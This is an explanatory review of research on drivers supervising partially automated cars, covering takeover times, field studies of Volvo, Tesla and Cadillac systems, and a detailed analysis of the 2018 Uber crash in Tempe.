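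The calculation treats the distribution as fixed, although drivers given ten seconds would take longer. It also assumes that everybody eventually responds, but a sleeping driver does not, however long the practical time budget. Zhang and colleagues warn that their meta-analysis cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes come from extreme cases like this, not the mean. Under UN rules for automated lane keeping, the car generally waits at least ten seconds after the request before stopping by itself.

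Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the time budget for taking over rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. They propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This would help if the car can tell a driver using a laptop from one watching the road, but the idea still needs testing, and it depends on predicting how long unusual drivers will take.

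### When a fast first action is a poor one

A driver who has just looked up from a screen can brake almost by reflex, and takeover time is measured only up to that point. Choosing between braking and changing lanes takes longer, because the driver has to know what is behind and alongside the car.

Gold and colleagues found that drivers who had been using automation braked and swerved much harder than manual drivers. When they had five seconds to take over, their accelerations averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, against 2.9 for manual drivers in the same situation. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. The experimenters had left the next lane empty, so skipping this check had no consequences. In the five-second group, three drivers stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

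Having more time after the first action did not fully make up for not having followed the traffic beforehand. Drivers taking over from automation with a seven-second budget had more time left to complete their manoeuvre than manual drivers with five seconds, but they still handled the car more roughly.

In the 51-study meta-analysis, shorter takeover times were also associated with harder braking and swerving, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crashes. Emergencies make people act both sooner and more violently, so a short takeover time may reflect a dangerous situation rather than cause the worse outcomes. Either way, a carmaker cannot demonstrate safety by showing that its drivers respond in two seconds.

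Some secondary tasks affect the quality of a takeover but not its speed, so measuring only takeover time misses their effect. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news took over as fast as drivers with no task, but then steered worse.

Drivers can also react quickly and still fail completely. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study of 32 people using Level 2 automation that reached its limits in a bend. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, including the time needed to get their hands to the wheel, which is well below the average in the meta-analysis. All 32 still crossed into the oncoming lane. In a second scenario, the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of them failed to override it by pressing the accelerator, although the experimenters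 had given half the participants an owner's-manual-style description of the system.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid the collision. It calls the period of readjustment after a takeover "stabilization", which can last much longer than the takeover itself. In a simulator experiment published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Their gaze also remained unsettled for some time if the system had handed over control because they were looking away from the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. During that time, a driver may be able to follow a straight road but is less ready for a second hazard.

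### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In most of these experiments, the car warns the driver to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied drivers on a test track who got no warning. The researchers, who worked at Volvo Cars, had 106 people supervise highly reliable automation in three experiments. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

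The researchers had explicitly told some drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Some also received reminders when they stopped supervising, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent, but even 19 percent is high for people who were doing what a supervisor is supposed to do.

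Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. They had watched the car drive itself for 30 minutes and apparently expected it to handle the object too. They had looked and had probably noticed the object, so the intervention failed at the understanding or deciding step.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) examined the responses of 76 such drivers in more detail. Those who crashed were later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. All the drivers who crashed had reported high trust that the car would avoid the object, while those with low trust acted in time. The experiment did not control how much drivers trusted the car, so the result does not prove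 that trust caused the crashes, but it fits the explanation based on expectations. It also suggests that a driver monitoring system that checks only eyes and hands would have detected no problem in many of the drivers who crashed.

Drivers on the same kind of track did much better when the car asked them to take over. In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues), 17 people used automation that they did not need to supervise, for a shorter or a longer period, before the car handed back control ahead of a road-work zone. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that all of them resumed control and none collided. They also drove about as well as after a stretch of manual driving, although the researchers had expected delayed and rougher responses from simulator studies.

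If each of those 17 drivers had a 28 percent chance of crashing, the chance that none would crash was about 1 in 240, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the two experiments differed in the hazard as well as the warning, so it is hard to credit the warning alone. Later test-track work strengthens the case for the warning, because it used the same event as the silent-failure experiments and a takeover request before that event also reduced crashes.

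Pipkorn thinks timing is the most likely reason her results differ from those in simulators. The car in her study issued the request shortly before the hazard came into view, so drivers already had control when they first saw it. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, the alarm and the crash appeared together, so drivers had to regain control while working out how to avoid the crash.

A takeover request is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real cars in situations that exceeded their steering ability. One car issued its takeover request on average 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Very few drivers could respond in that time. The paper compares these warnings with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which it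 treats as the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. That minimum is too short, since many drivers take longer than the average.

### The limits of simulators

Nearly all the evidence on takeover times comes from simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, count only three on-road and two test-track studies among the 129 in the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may get the direction of an effect right, such as handheld devices slowing people down, but not the number of seconds.

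These studies can overestimate or underestimate how long drivers take to respond on the road. People may react more slowly in a simulator because a simulated crash hurts nobody. But participants know that they are in an experiment and have usually practised a handover, so they expect something to happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one experimental condition, and a second takeover is about a second faster than the first. An owner who has had no takeover request in months resembles a participant on the first trial who had no practice drive.

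Published mean takeover times can also be too low, because they leave out participants who never reacted and so had no time to record.

Measurements in real cars do not show which bias is larger. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Jarosch and colleagues describe a road experiment without urgent situations, in which averages ranged from about 3 to 5 seconds. The difference may depend more on who was driving and what they were doing than on the setting.

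The sessions are also short. Gold and colleagues waited about a quarter of an hour before the takeover request, and Victor and colleagues waited half an hour. Half an hour was long enough for some drivers on a test track to rely on the car for their safety, but it is much too short to develop the habits that owners form over months.

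## What drivers do over months of ordinary use

Naturalistic driving studies cover the weeks of routine driving that experiments leave out. Researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors and let people drive wherever they like, with no experimenter on board. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), cameras filmed the road, the driver's face, hands and lap, and the footwell, while other equipment logged speed, braking and lane position. Analysts watched samples of the video and coded where drivers looked and what they were doing. Russell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people stopped behaving differently for the cameras within an hour. But people who know researchers will see the recording may still avoid the worst things they do in private.

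Several of these studies found that drivers look away or let go of the wheel more often when the automation is on, but one of the largest found no clear difference. It is also hard to tell whether automation causes the inattention, because drivers choose when to switch it on.

### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centered in its lane and requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more distracted than when driving manually. This suggests that the distraction comes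 mainly from automating the steering, because drivers who aren't steering lose a reminder to look up.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later found errors in the video coding and corrected its results. In its correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS states that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. That seems to confuse the change over time with the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the same ten drivers with 19 others. In the last two weeks, the original ten had 17.4 times the odds of driving with both hands off when using Pilot Assist as when driving manually, and 9.55 times the odds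 in their own first two weeks of Pilot Assist.

Both ratios are imprecise (the 95 percent confidence intervals are 3.4 to 88 and 2.7 to 33), and they are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total on the roads studied. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of that hour, or less than four minutes, up from about half a minute in the first two weeks. One or two drivers could account for most of the increase.

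The other two groups borrowed the same cars after software updates. The table shows the share of time each group spent on tasks that needed both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) | Time on tasks, driving manually | Time on tasks, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1, then 16.8 percent | 5.7, then 18.8 percent |
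| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8, then 9.6 percent | 7.4, then 24.7 percent |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2, then 18.7 percent | 31.8, then 33.7 percent |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were less careful with it. This decline in care was statistically significant for group B and narrowly missed significance for group A. The two groups also differed in what they did. Group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less over time, so its decline came from other activities, such as eating and grooming.

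Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and stayed that way. Its drivers had newer software, which kept the lane centering on through more curves and past more exits. They also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups, and their training had emphasized the benefits of the systems, while groups A and B had heard mainly about the limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, suggests that people adapt sooner when they drive a lot on roads where the system performs well. The trial cannot separate this explanation from the differences in software and training. But group C did most of the automated driving in the trial, and heavy users presumably do most of it on public roads too, so group C's behavior may be a better guide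 to the risk than the slower change in groups A and B.

### Where drivers look when control changes hands

Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT studied a much shorter period in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021). They compared where the same drivers looked before and after switching off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in 290 non-emergency cases on the highway. With Autopilot on, drivers looked down or towards the center screen far more often, and often for longer, according to Engadget's *Tesla drivers become 'inattentive' when using Autopilot, study finds*. They did not compensate with longer looks at the road. The researchers presumed that the glances down or towards the screen had nothing to do with driving because of their direction, although a driver may also look at the screen to check the route.

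In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues then studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to see whether inattention builds up while Autopilot is running. As soon as drivers switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the center screen more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The vigilance decrement develops over minutes, so it cannot explain such a sudden change. The change looks more like a habit that these owners had already formed, or a decision to switch on Autopilot in order to do something else.

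Pnina Gershon and colleagues, also at MIT, studied Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped highways. *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (Dalgaard, 2021) reports that drivers often took back control during a journey, to carry out a manoeuvre or because they wanted to drive for a while, and then handed it back to the car. Gershon described this as a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system. The results surprised the researchers; Gershon had expected drivers to turn Super Cruise on when it became available and off when they left the highway.

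Sharing control in this way gives a supervisor regular practice, which Bainbridge's plant operators lacked. But these drivers chose when to take over, so they were presumably ready. Takeovers went less smoothly when Super Cruise switched itself off. MIT researchers examined 265 such events among 14 people who each drove a Cadillac for a month, about one for every 21 miles of automated driving. The typical share of glances at the road fell from 91 percent before the system disengaged to 69 percent afterwards. Drivers were probably checking the dashboard to find out what had happened, but they looked at the road less just as they became responsible for steering.

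### What owners report

Surveys can reach many more people than camera studies. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users of the systems in Cadillacs, Nissans and Infinitis, and Teslas, with about 200 owners for each system. Many of them treated their cars as self-driving. Reagan and colleagues note that the potential for misuse seems to differ significantly between makes.

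Drivers can also report their beliefs and intentions, which a camera cannot record. Reagan and colleagues describe interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues in which some Tesla owners admitted to defeating the steering-wheel sensors so that they could keep their hands off the wheel without getting alerts. Volunteers are unlikely to try that in a borrowed car full of cameras.

Surveys are much weaker evidence of how often people look away and for how long. Few drivers could accurately estimate how long their glances last, and a person who honestly reports being attentive may still look at a phone for three seconds at a time. "Treating a car as self-driving" may mean anything from feeling relaxed to reading a book. IIHS surveyed regular users, so its sample left out owners who had tried the automation and given it up, and these owners were probably more wary.

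Trust ratings can also mislead, because higher trust may reflect better knowledge of a system rather than complacency. Drivers in the study by Russell and colleagues came to trust the speed control more over four weeks, and their comments suggested that this was partly because they had learned its limits.

### Whether automation causes the inattention

Drivers tend to use automation when driving is already easy. Russell and colleagues found that the odds of activating it were about half as high in rain as in clear weather, and about twice as high on controlled-access interstates as on roads in business or industrial areas. In *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (2022), Stapel, Happee and colleagues found that Dutch drivers used Level 2 automation about 60 percent of the time on highways but less than 8 percent on roads with speed limits below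 70 km/h.

Drivers may look away more with automation on because they use it more on easy roads. Suppose a driver looks away 20 percent of the time on easy roads and 10 percent on difficult ones, whether or not the automation is on. She splits her driving time equally between the two, and uses automation for 80 percent of the easy driving and 20 percent of the difficult driving. She will then look away 18 percent of the time with automation and 12 percent without it. A researcher who ignored the type of road would conclude that automation had increased inattention by half, when it had no effect.

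Russell and colleagues dealt with this problem by adjusting for road type, weather, traffic, the driver's age and sex, and the model of car. They lent ten cars of five makes to 120 drivers for four weeks each, and the drivers covered 216,585 miles. Drivers were doing something besides driving in 66 percent of the video samples with no automation and 60 percent with both steering and speed automated. After adjustment, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it did not change over the four weeks. When drivers were doing another task, their eyes were off the road 13.2 percent of the time with both steering and speed automated and 11.7 percent with no automation, but this difference was not significant either.

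This is the best evidence against the claim that automation makes drivers inattentive, because the sample was several times larger than in the Volvo and Tesla studies. It also raises doubt about whether the growth in distraction over four weeks was typical. However, Russell and colleagues defined other tasks broadly. The most common was interacting with a passenger, followed by adjusting or watching the instrument panel, which may be part of supervising the automation. All the drivers also borrowed the cars, which dated from 2015 to 2017, so the results may not apply to owners who have used a better system for years.

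To provide a baseline, Stapel and colleagues asked drivers not to use automation for one month, then let them use it as they liked for two. They could analyze data from only 10 of the 20 participants. On highways, drivers moved their heads from side to side about as much with automated steering and speed control as they had in the manual month. But they moved their heads more when they drove manually in the later two months, perhaps because they took over for lane changes and other demanding moments. Comparing automated driving only with this later manual driving would have suggested that automation reduced scanning. Head movement also didn't change consistently as drivers gained experience. It is a weak measure, though, because a driver can look at a phone with little head movement. The researchers tried to infer gaze from head position, but the results were not accurate enough to use.

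The Tesla comparisons at the moment of switching also reduce the problem, because the driver and the road are nearly the same just before and just after, but they don't remove it. A driver who switches Autopilot off to leave the highway needs to watch the road closely at that moment, and one who switches it on may have just reached a quiet stretch. Some of the change in glances would therefore have happened anyway. That is probably not true of the whole 32 percent jump in hands-free driving, because drivers have to hold the wheel even on a quiet road when the car isn't steering.

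Traffic can affect where drivers look about as much as automation does. Morando's *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* found that glances depended closely on whether the automation was on, whether there was a vehicle ahead and how light it was. According to Stapel and colleagues, this 2019 study followed 17 drivers over ten months. Automation reduced the share of time drivers looked at the center of the road by about 3 percent, while following another vehicle raised it by about 4 percent. But drivers' individual looks at the road were longer with automation, so they did not simply pay less attention.

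Some researchers treat looking away as a sensible response to having less to do. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) tests a model based on this idea against data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, which people also used for commuting and leisure. The model slightly overestimated how long drivers looked at things inside the car when lane centering was on and underestimated it when lane centering was off. Lane centering therefore made less difference to how long these drivers looked away than it would have for an optimal supervisor under the model's assumptions.

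Some evidence suggests that supervising can be harder work than driving. According to Reagan and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues tested the same people on the same routes before and after six weeks of using a partially automated car. After six weeks, drivers had a higher workload with the automation than without it. Practice made automated driving less demanding only on the simpler interstate. This result fits the depletion account of vigilance and seems to conflict with the idea that automation always leaves drivers with attention to spare.

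Automation probably leads some drivers, especially regular users, to look away more than they would on the same road without it. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence that it grows steadily over the first month is weaker.

Drivers who look away only in easy conditions are still at risk. They can wait for a gap in traffic before picking up a phone, which protects them from hazards they can foresee. But the car may misread a faded lane marking on an empty road, and drivers can't predict that from the traffic. Reagan and colleagues cite 2014 research by Victor and others, which found that the longer drivers look away, the more likely they are to miss a threat that emerges meanwhile.

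### Hands-free and city-capable systems

Many more people now use these systems, and on more kinds of road. *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* (Mixon, 2026), written for Ford, reports that the company added more than half a million cars with BlueCruise in 2025, for a total of 1.22 million. The number of equipped cars therefore grew by about 70 percent in a year, which would explain most of the 88 percent rise in use, so individual owners may not be relying on BlueCruise much more than before.

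Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard that supports the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving in 2025 across all classes of road. Its safety comparisons include how often automatic emergency braking activated, which doesn't show whether the driver was watching. In 2026, TechSpot described an Uber driver who supervised his Tesla as it drove him through San Francisco neighborhoods and past a construction zone. One driver's account can't show what is typical, but he used automation in town, where the Dutch drivers hardly used it.

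The naturalistic evidence on glances comes mostly from older systems on highways, and there seems to be little comparable independent research on city driving. City streets demand more attention, which might keep drivers watching, but they also give an inattentive driver less time to react, because a pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van. Driver-monitoring cameras also complicate the measurements. Gershon has described "check behaviors", in which a driver glances up just long enough to avoid an alert, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. A study that measured only time with eyes on the road would count those glances as attention.

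Automation that works on city streets also changes the problem of drivers choosing when to engage it. An owner who uses it for nearly every trip no longer reserves it for easy roads, but also does very little manual driving to compare it with. To learn what the automation has changed, researchers would need to record the owner driving manually before starting to use it, as in the Dutch study, or ask the owner to make some trips without it.

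## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Studies of ordinary driving record many glances away from the road but few crashes, so they are poor evidence of what happens when a glance coincides with an error by the car. The two coincided on the night of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car logged what its sensors detected and a camera filmed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, so the NTSB could compare the log with the video almost moment by moment. Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone. But Uber had also removed or switched off several safeguards that might have saved Herzberg, and people still disagree about which failure caused the crash.

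### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had driven itself for the previous 19 minutes. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, well away from any crosswalk. The table combines the car's log with the video of Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
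|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle, not in its path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Relabels her an unknown object and treats her as stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabels her a bicycle, still not in its path | Still looking down |
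| 1.5 | Relabels her "unknown", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Relabels her a bicycle in its path, recognizes an emergency and holds back braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to hold back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

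The car detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how objects of that type usually move. Whenever Herzberg's label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, and with them the record of her sideways movement. It then treated her as stationary or, if the label lasted a moment longer, as travelling along the next lane like other traffic.

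Uber had, in effect, left the operator to handle a foreseeable hazard. It had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, even though its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians and its training course used motorized dummies to prepare operators for them.

When the software recognized the emergency, the car was roughly 73 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 0.85 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, although police tests found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. Full braking at that moment would have stopped the car just short of her if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take time to build up force, but the impact would at least have been slower. Instead, the software waited one second,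 as programmed, and then calculated that braking within the cap still could not prevent a collision. The car had slowed a little by then, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed at least three weeks of training. The NTSB counted 73 earlier runs of the route with the automation on, though one critic says the crash happened on the 73rd. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Nobody tested her for drugs, but a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no reason for a test.

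Investigators found that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The police counted more than 200 such glances in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). Records from the streaming company show that her account was playing a television program throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log shows no interaction at the time.

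The operator's longest glance away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, more than five times as long as the one just before the crash. It happened on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier, and nothing went wrong. An operator who has experiences like this will probably conclude that looking away is safe.

The operator seems to have started the drive with a habit of looking away or a plan to do so, like the Tesla owners who looked away as soon as they switched Autopilot on. The timing does not fit a simple vigilance decrement, since the 26.5-second glance came about 15 minutes after she reached public roads, and the video appears to show her handling something in the console before she left Uber's site.

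About 19 minutes before the crash, the supervisor took control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. That response time is close to the average in simulator studies. Later on the same trip, she missed a failure that came with no useful warning.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The 4-second estimate counts from when the car first detected her, about 350 feet away. The car was then finishing a bend, where drivers tend to watch their own lane, so even an attentive operator might not have seen her. The 2-second estimate therefore counts from when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car was then 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the neighboring lane.

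At 0.92 g, a car travelling at 44 mph takes about 2.1 seconds to stop. The NTSB subtracted this braking time from the time to impact, which left about 3.5 seconds from first detection and 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight. This method is too pessimistic, because a braking car covers less ground each second and so takes longer to arrive. It is more accurate to subtract the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*, which is about 70 feet. The car was covering 64.5 feet per second, so the operator had

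(243 − 70) / 64.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds.

The same calculation from 350 feet gives 4.3 seconds. Slowing the car earlier would also have given Herzberg more time to walk out of its path, so the operator might not have had to stop it.

Even so, 2.7 seconds leaves little margin, because it is almost exactly the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. An attentive operator with a foot above the brake would have acted faster than someone putting down a book, but would have had no alarm. The operator would also have had to judge that the car would not brake by itself, and Uber had instructed operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent. Some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments hit an object while looking at it. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time seems reasonable, but it allows for a substantial chance of failure.

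In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Marc Green, who writes about human error and has worked as an expert witness, argues that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg. He focuses on how far away a driver could have seen her. In a police test, an officer who was expecting a pedestrian saw a stand-in from 637 feet. The police reduced this distance to 143 feet to allow for a driver who was not expecting anyone. Green objects that the stand-in was in the wrong place, because Herzberg was probably still on the median when the car was 637 feet away.

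He repeats the calculation with the NTSB's figure of 350 feet, which the police's reductions bring down to only about 79 feet. But 350 feet was the car's distance from Herzberg when its radar first detected her, not the greatest distance at which a person could see her, so there is no good reason to apply those reductions to it.

The police's own figure gives Green a better argument. Braking to a stop would have taken 70 of the 143 feet, leaving about 1.1 seconds to react. The police put the likely reaction time at 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, so even on their assumptions some alert drivers would have failed to stop in time. Herzberg was also wearing dark clothes, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. She becomes visible in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, although NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the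 video suggests.

Supervising automation may make it even harder to respond in time. Green's *Death By Uber 3* describes a simulator study in which people supervising automation took an average of about 2.4 seconds to respond to a vehicle entering from the left, compared with 0.9 seconds for people driving manually. A response time of 2.4 seconds would have been just fast enough in Tempe, but many of the slower supervisors would have responded too late.

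Green overstates his case when he concludes that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". He accepts elsewhere that Vasquez would have had a better chance of avoiding the collision if she had been watching the road. Even a late response could have made the impact less severe.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and monitored the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet to make recording easier. Needing only one person per car allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a second person who could watch the road and remind the driver of their duties, and gave the driver a reason to look away.

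Five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, leaving each operator alone with a highly repetitive task. A second person would not always have been watching the road either, but Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream a television show beside a colleague.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

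Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, braking delayed the car long enough for her to get out of its way.

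These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British research organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard car of the same model, and that car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that an ordinary safety feature would have prevented Herzberg's death or made it much less likely. The warning alone would have been less reliable, because a driver who had to stop would have had only about 1.4 seconds to react to it.

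Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, even though its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car.

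Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and the 18 were only those it happened to catch. The company knew that operators used phones but had no good estimate of how often. Relying on reports also worked less well once operators drove alone, because no colleague was in the car to report them. The NTSB found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. If her earlier trips resembled her last one, a supervisor could have discovered the problem by watching almost any three minutes of video.

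### The dispute over the cause

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

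The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez but not Uber. Her lawyers argued, according to Phoenix New Times, that Uber had knowingly put the public at risk to stay competitive. Their motion relied heavily on the NTSB's findings, so it adds little independent evidence about the cause.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but says the agency's conclusion contradicts that analysis. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and said that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Green argues that if the lapse was typical, the real cause was the job that produced it. Uber had years and large resources to prevent the crash, while Vasquez had a few seconds.

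He suspects that the NTSB singled out Vasquez because her failure came just before the impact. But the software also failed just before the impact, and Herzberg was in the road at that moment. He also repeats Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that "complacency" is only a label.

Green overstates the disagreement when he says the NTSB held Vasquez solely responsible, since the agency criticized Uber at length. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, accused both Vasquez and Uber of complacency in a separate statement. He thought Vasquez relaxed because the car had completed the route so many times, and that Uber dropped the second operator because its tests were going well.

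A company can predict that some of its operators will look away, even if each of them could have avoided it. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. If operators had used a phone on only 1 percent of those runs (an invented figure), 500 runs would have had a distracted operator. Uber could then have been almost certain that lapses would happen, without knowing which operators would have them. A company in that position needs safeguards that still work when an operator is not watching.

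Vasquez may still have been able to leave her phone in her bag. Attention can drift unintentionally, but a person has to decide to start a television show. Dull work may well tempt people to bring their own entertainment, but the laboratory experiments on complacency do not show that it makes them do so, because the experimenters supplied the competing tasks.

How much the job itself contributed to the crash depends partly on how many other operators used their phones on solo night shifts. If most did, the job was probably the main problem, and if hardly any did, Vasquez's own choices matter more. Routine video review would have shown how common phone use was. The crash alone is not evidence of that, because investigators examined this trip only after it had ended in a death. It is also not evidence of whether Vasquez looked at her phone more with the automation on than she did in an ordinary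 car.

Although this is only one case, it shows that training, a strict rule and a camera don't guarantee an attentive supervisor, since Uber had all three. It also shows how safeguards can fail together, because the operator was relying on software that depended on the operator in an emergency.

The NTSB (2019) sent six recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona, the association of state motor-vehicle agencies and Uber. It asked Arizona to require developers to explain how they would manage inattentive operators, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of the recommendations relied on simply telling operators to pay attention.

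### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It went back to two people per car, so the person behind the wheel no longer had to record events. A new camera system sounded a chime when that person looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also limited time behind the wheel to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. Operators could previously drive for up to ten hours.

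Uber also made the car less dependent on the operator. Its engineers changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. This resolved the incompatibility, so Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on. Uber's own software stopped holding back emergency braking and would now brake to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. It also kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

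Uber simulated the crash with its newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual object, because the engineers already knew which crash it had to avoid. The NTSB said only that the new oversight of operators "begins to address" the earlier deficiencies, and it gave no figures on whether operators watched the road more.

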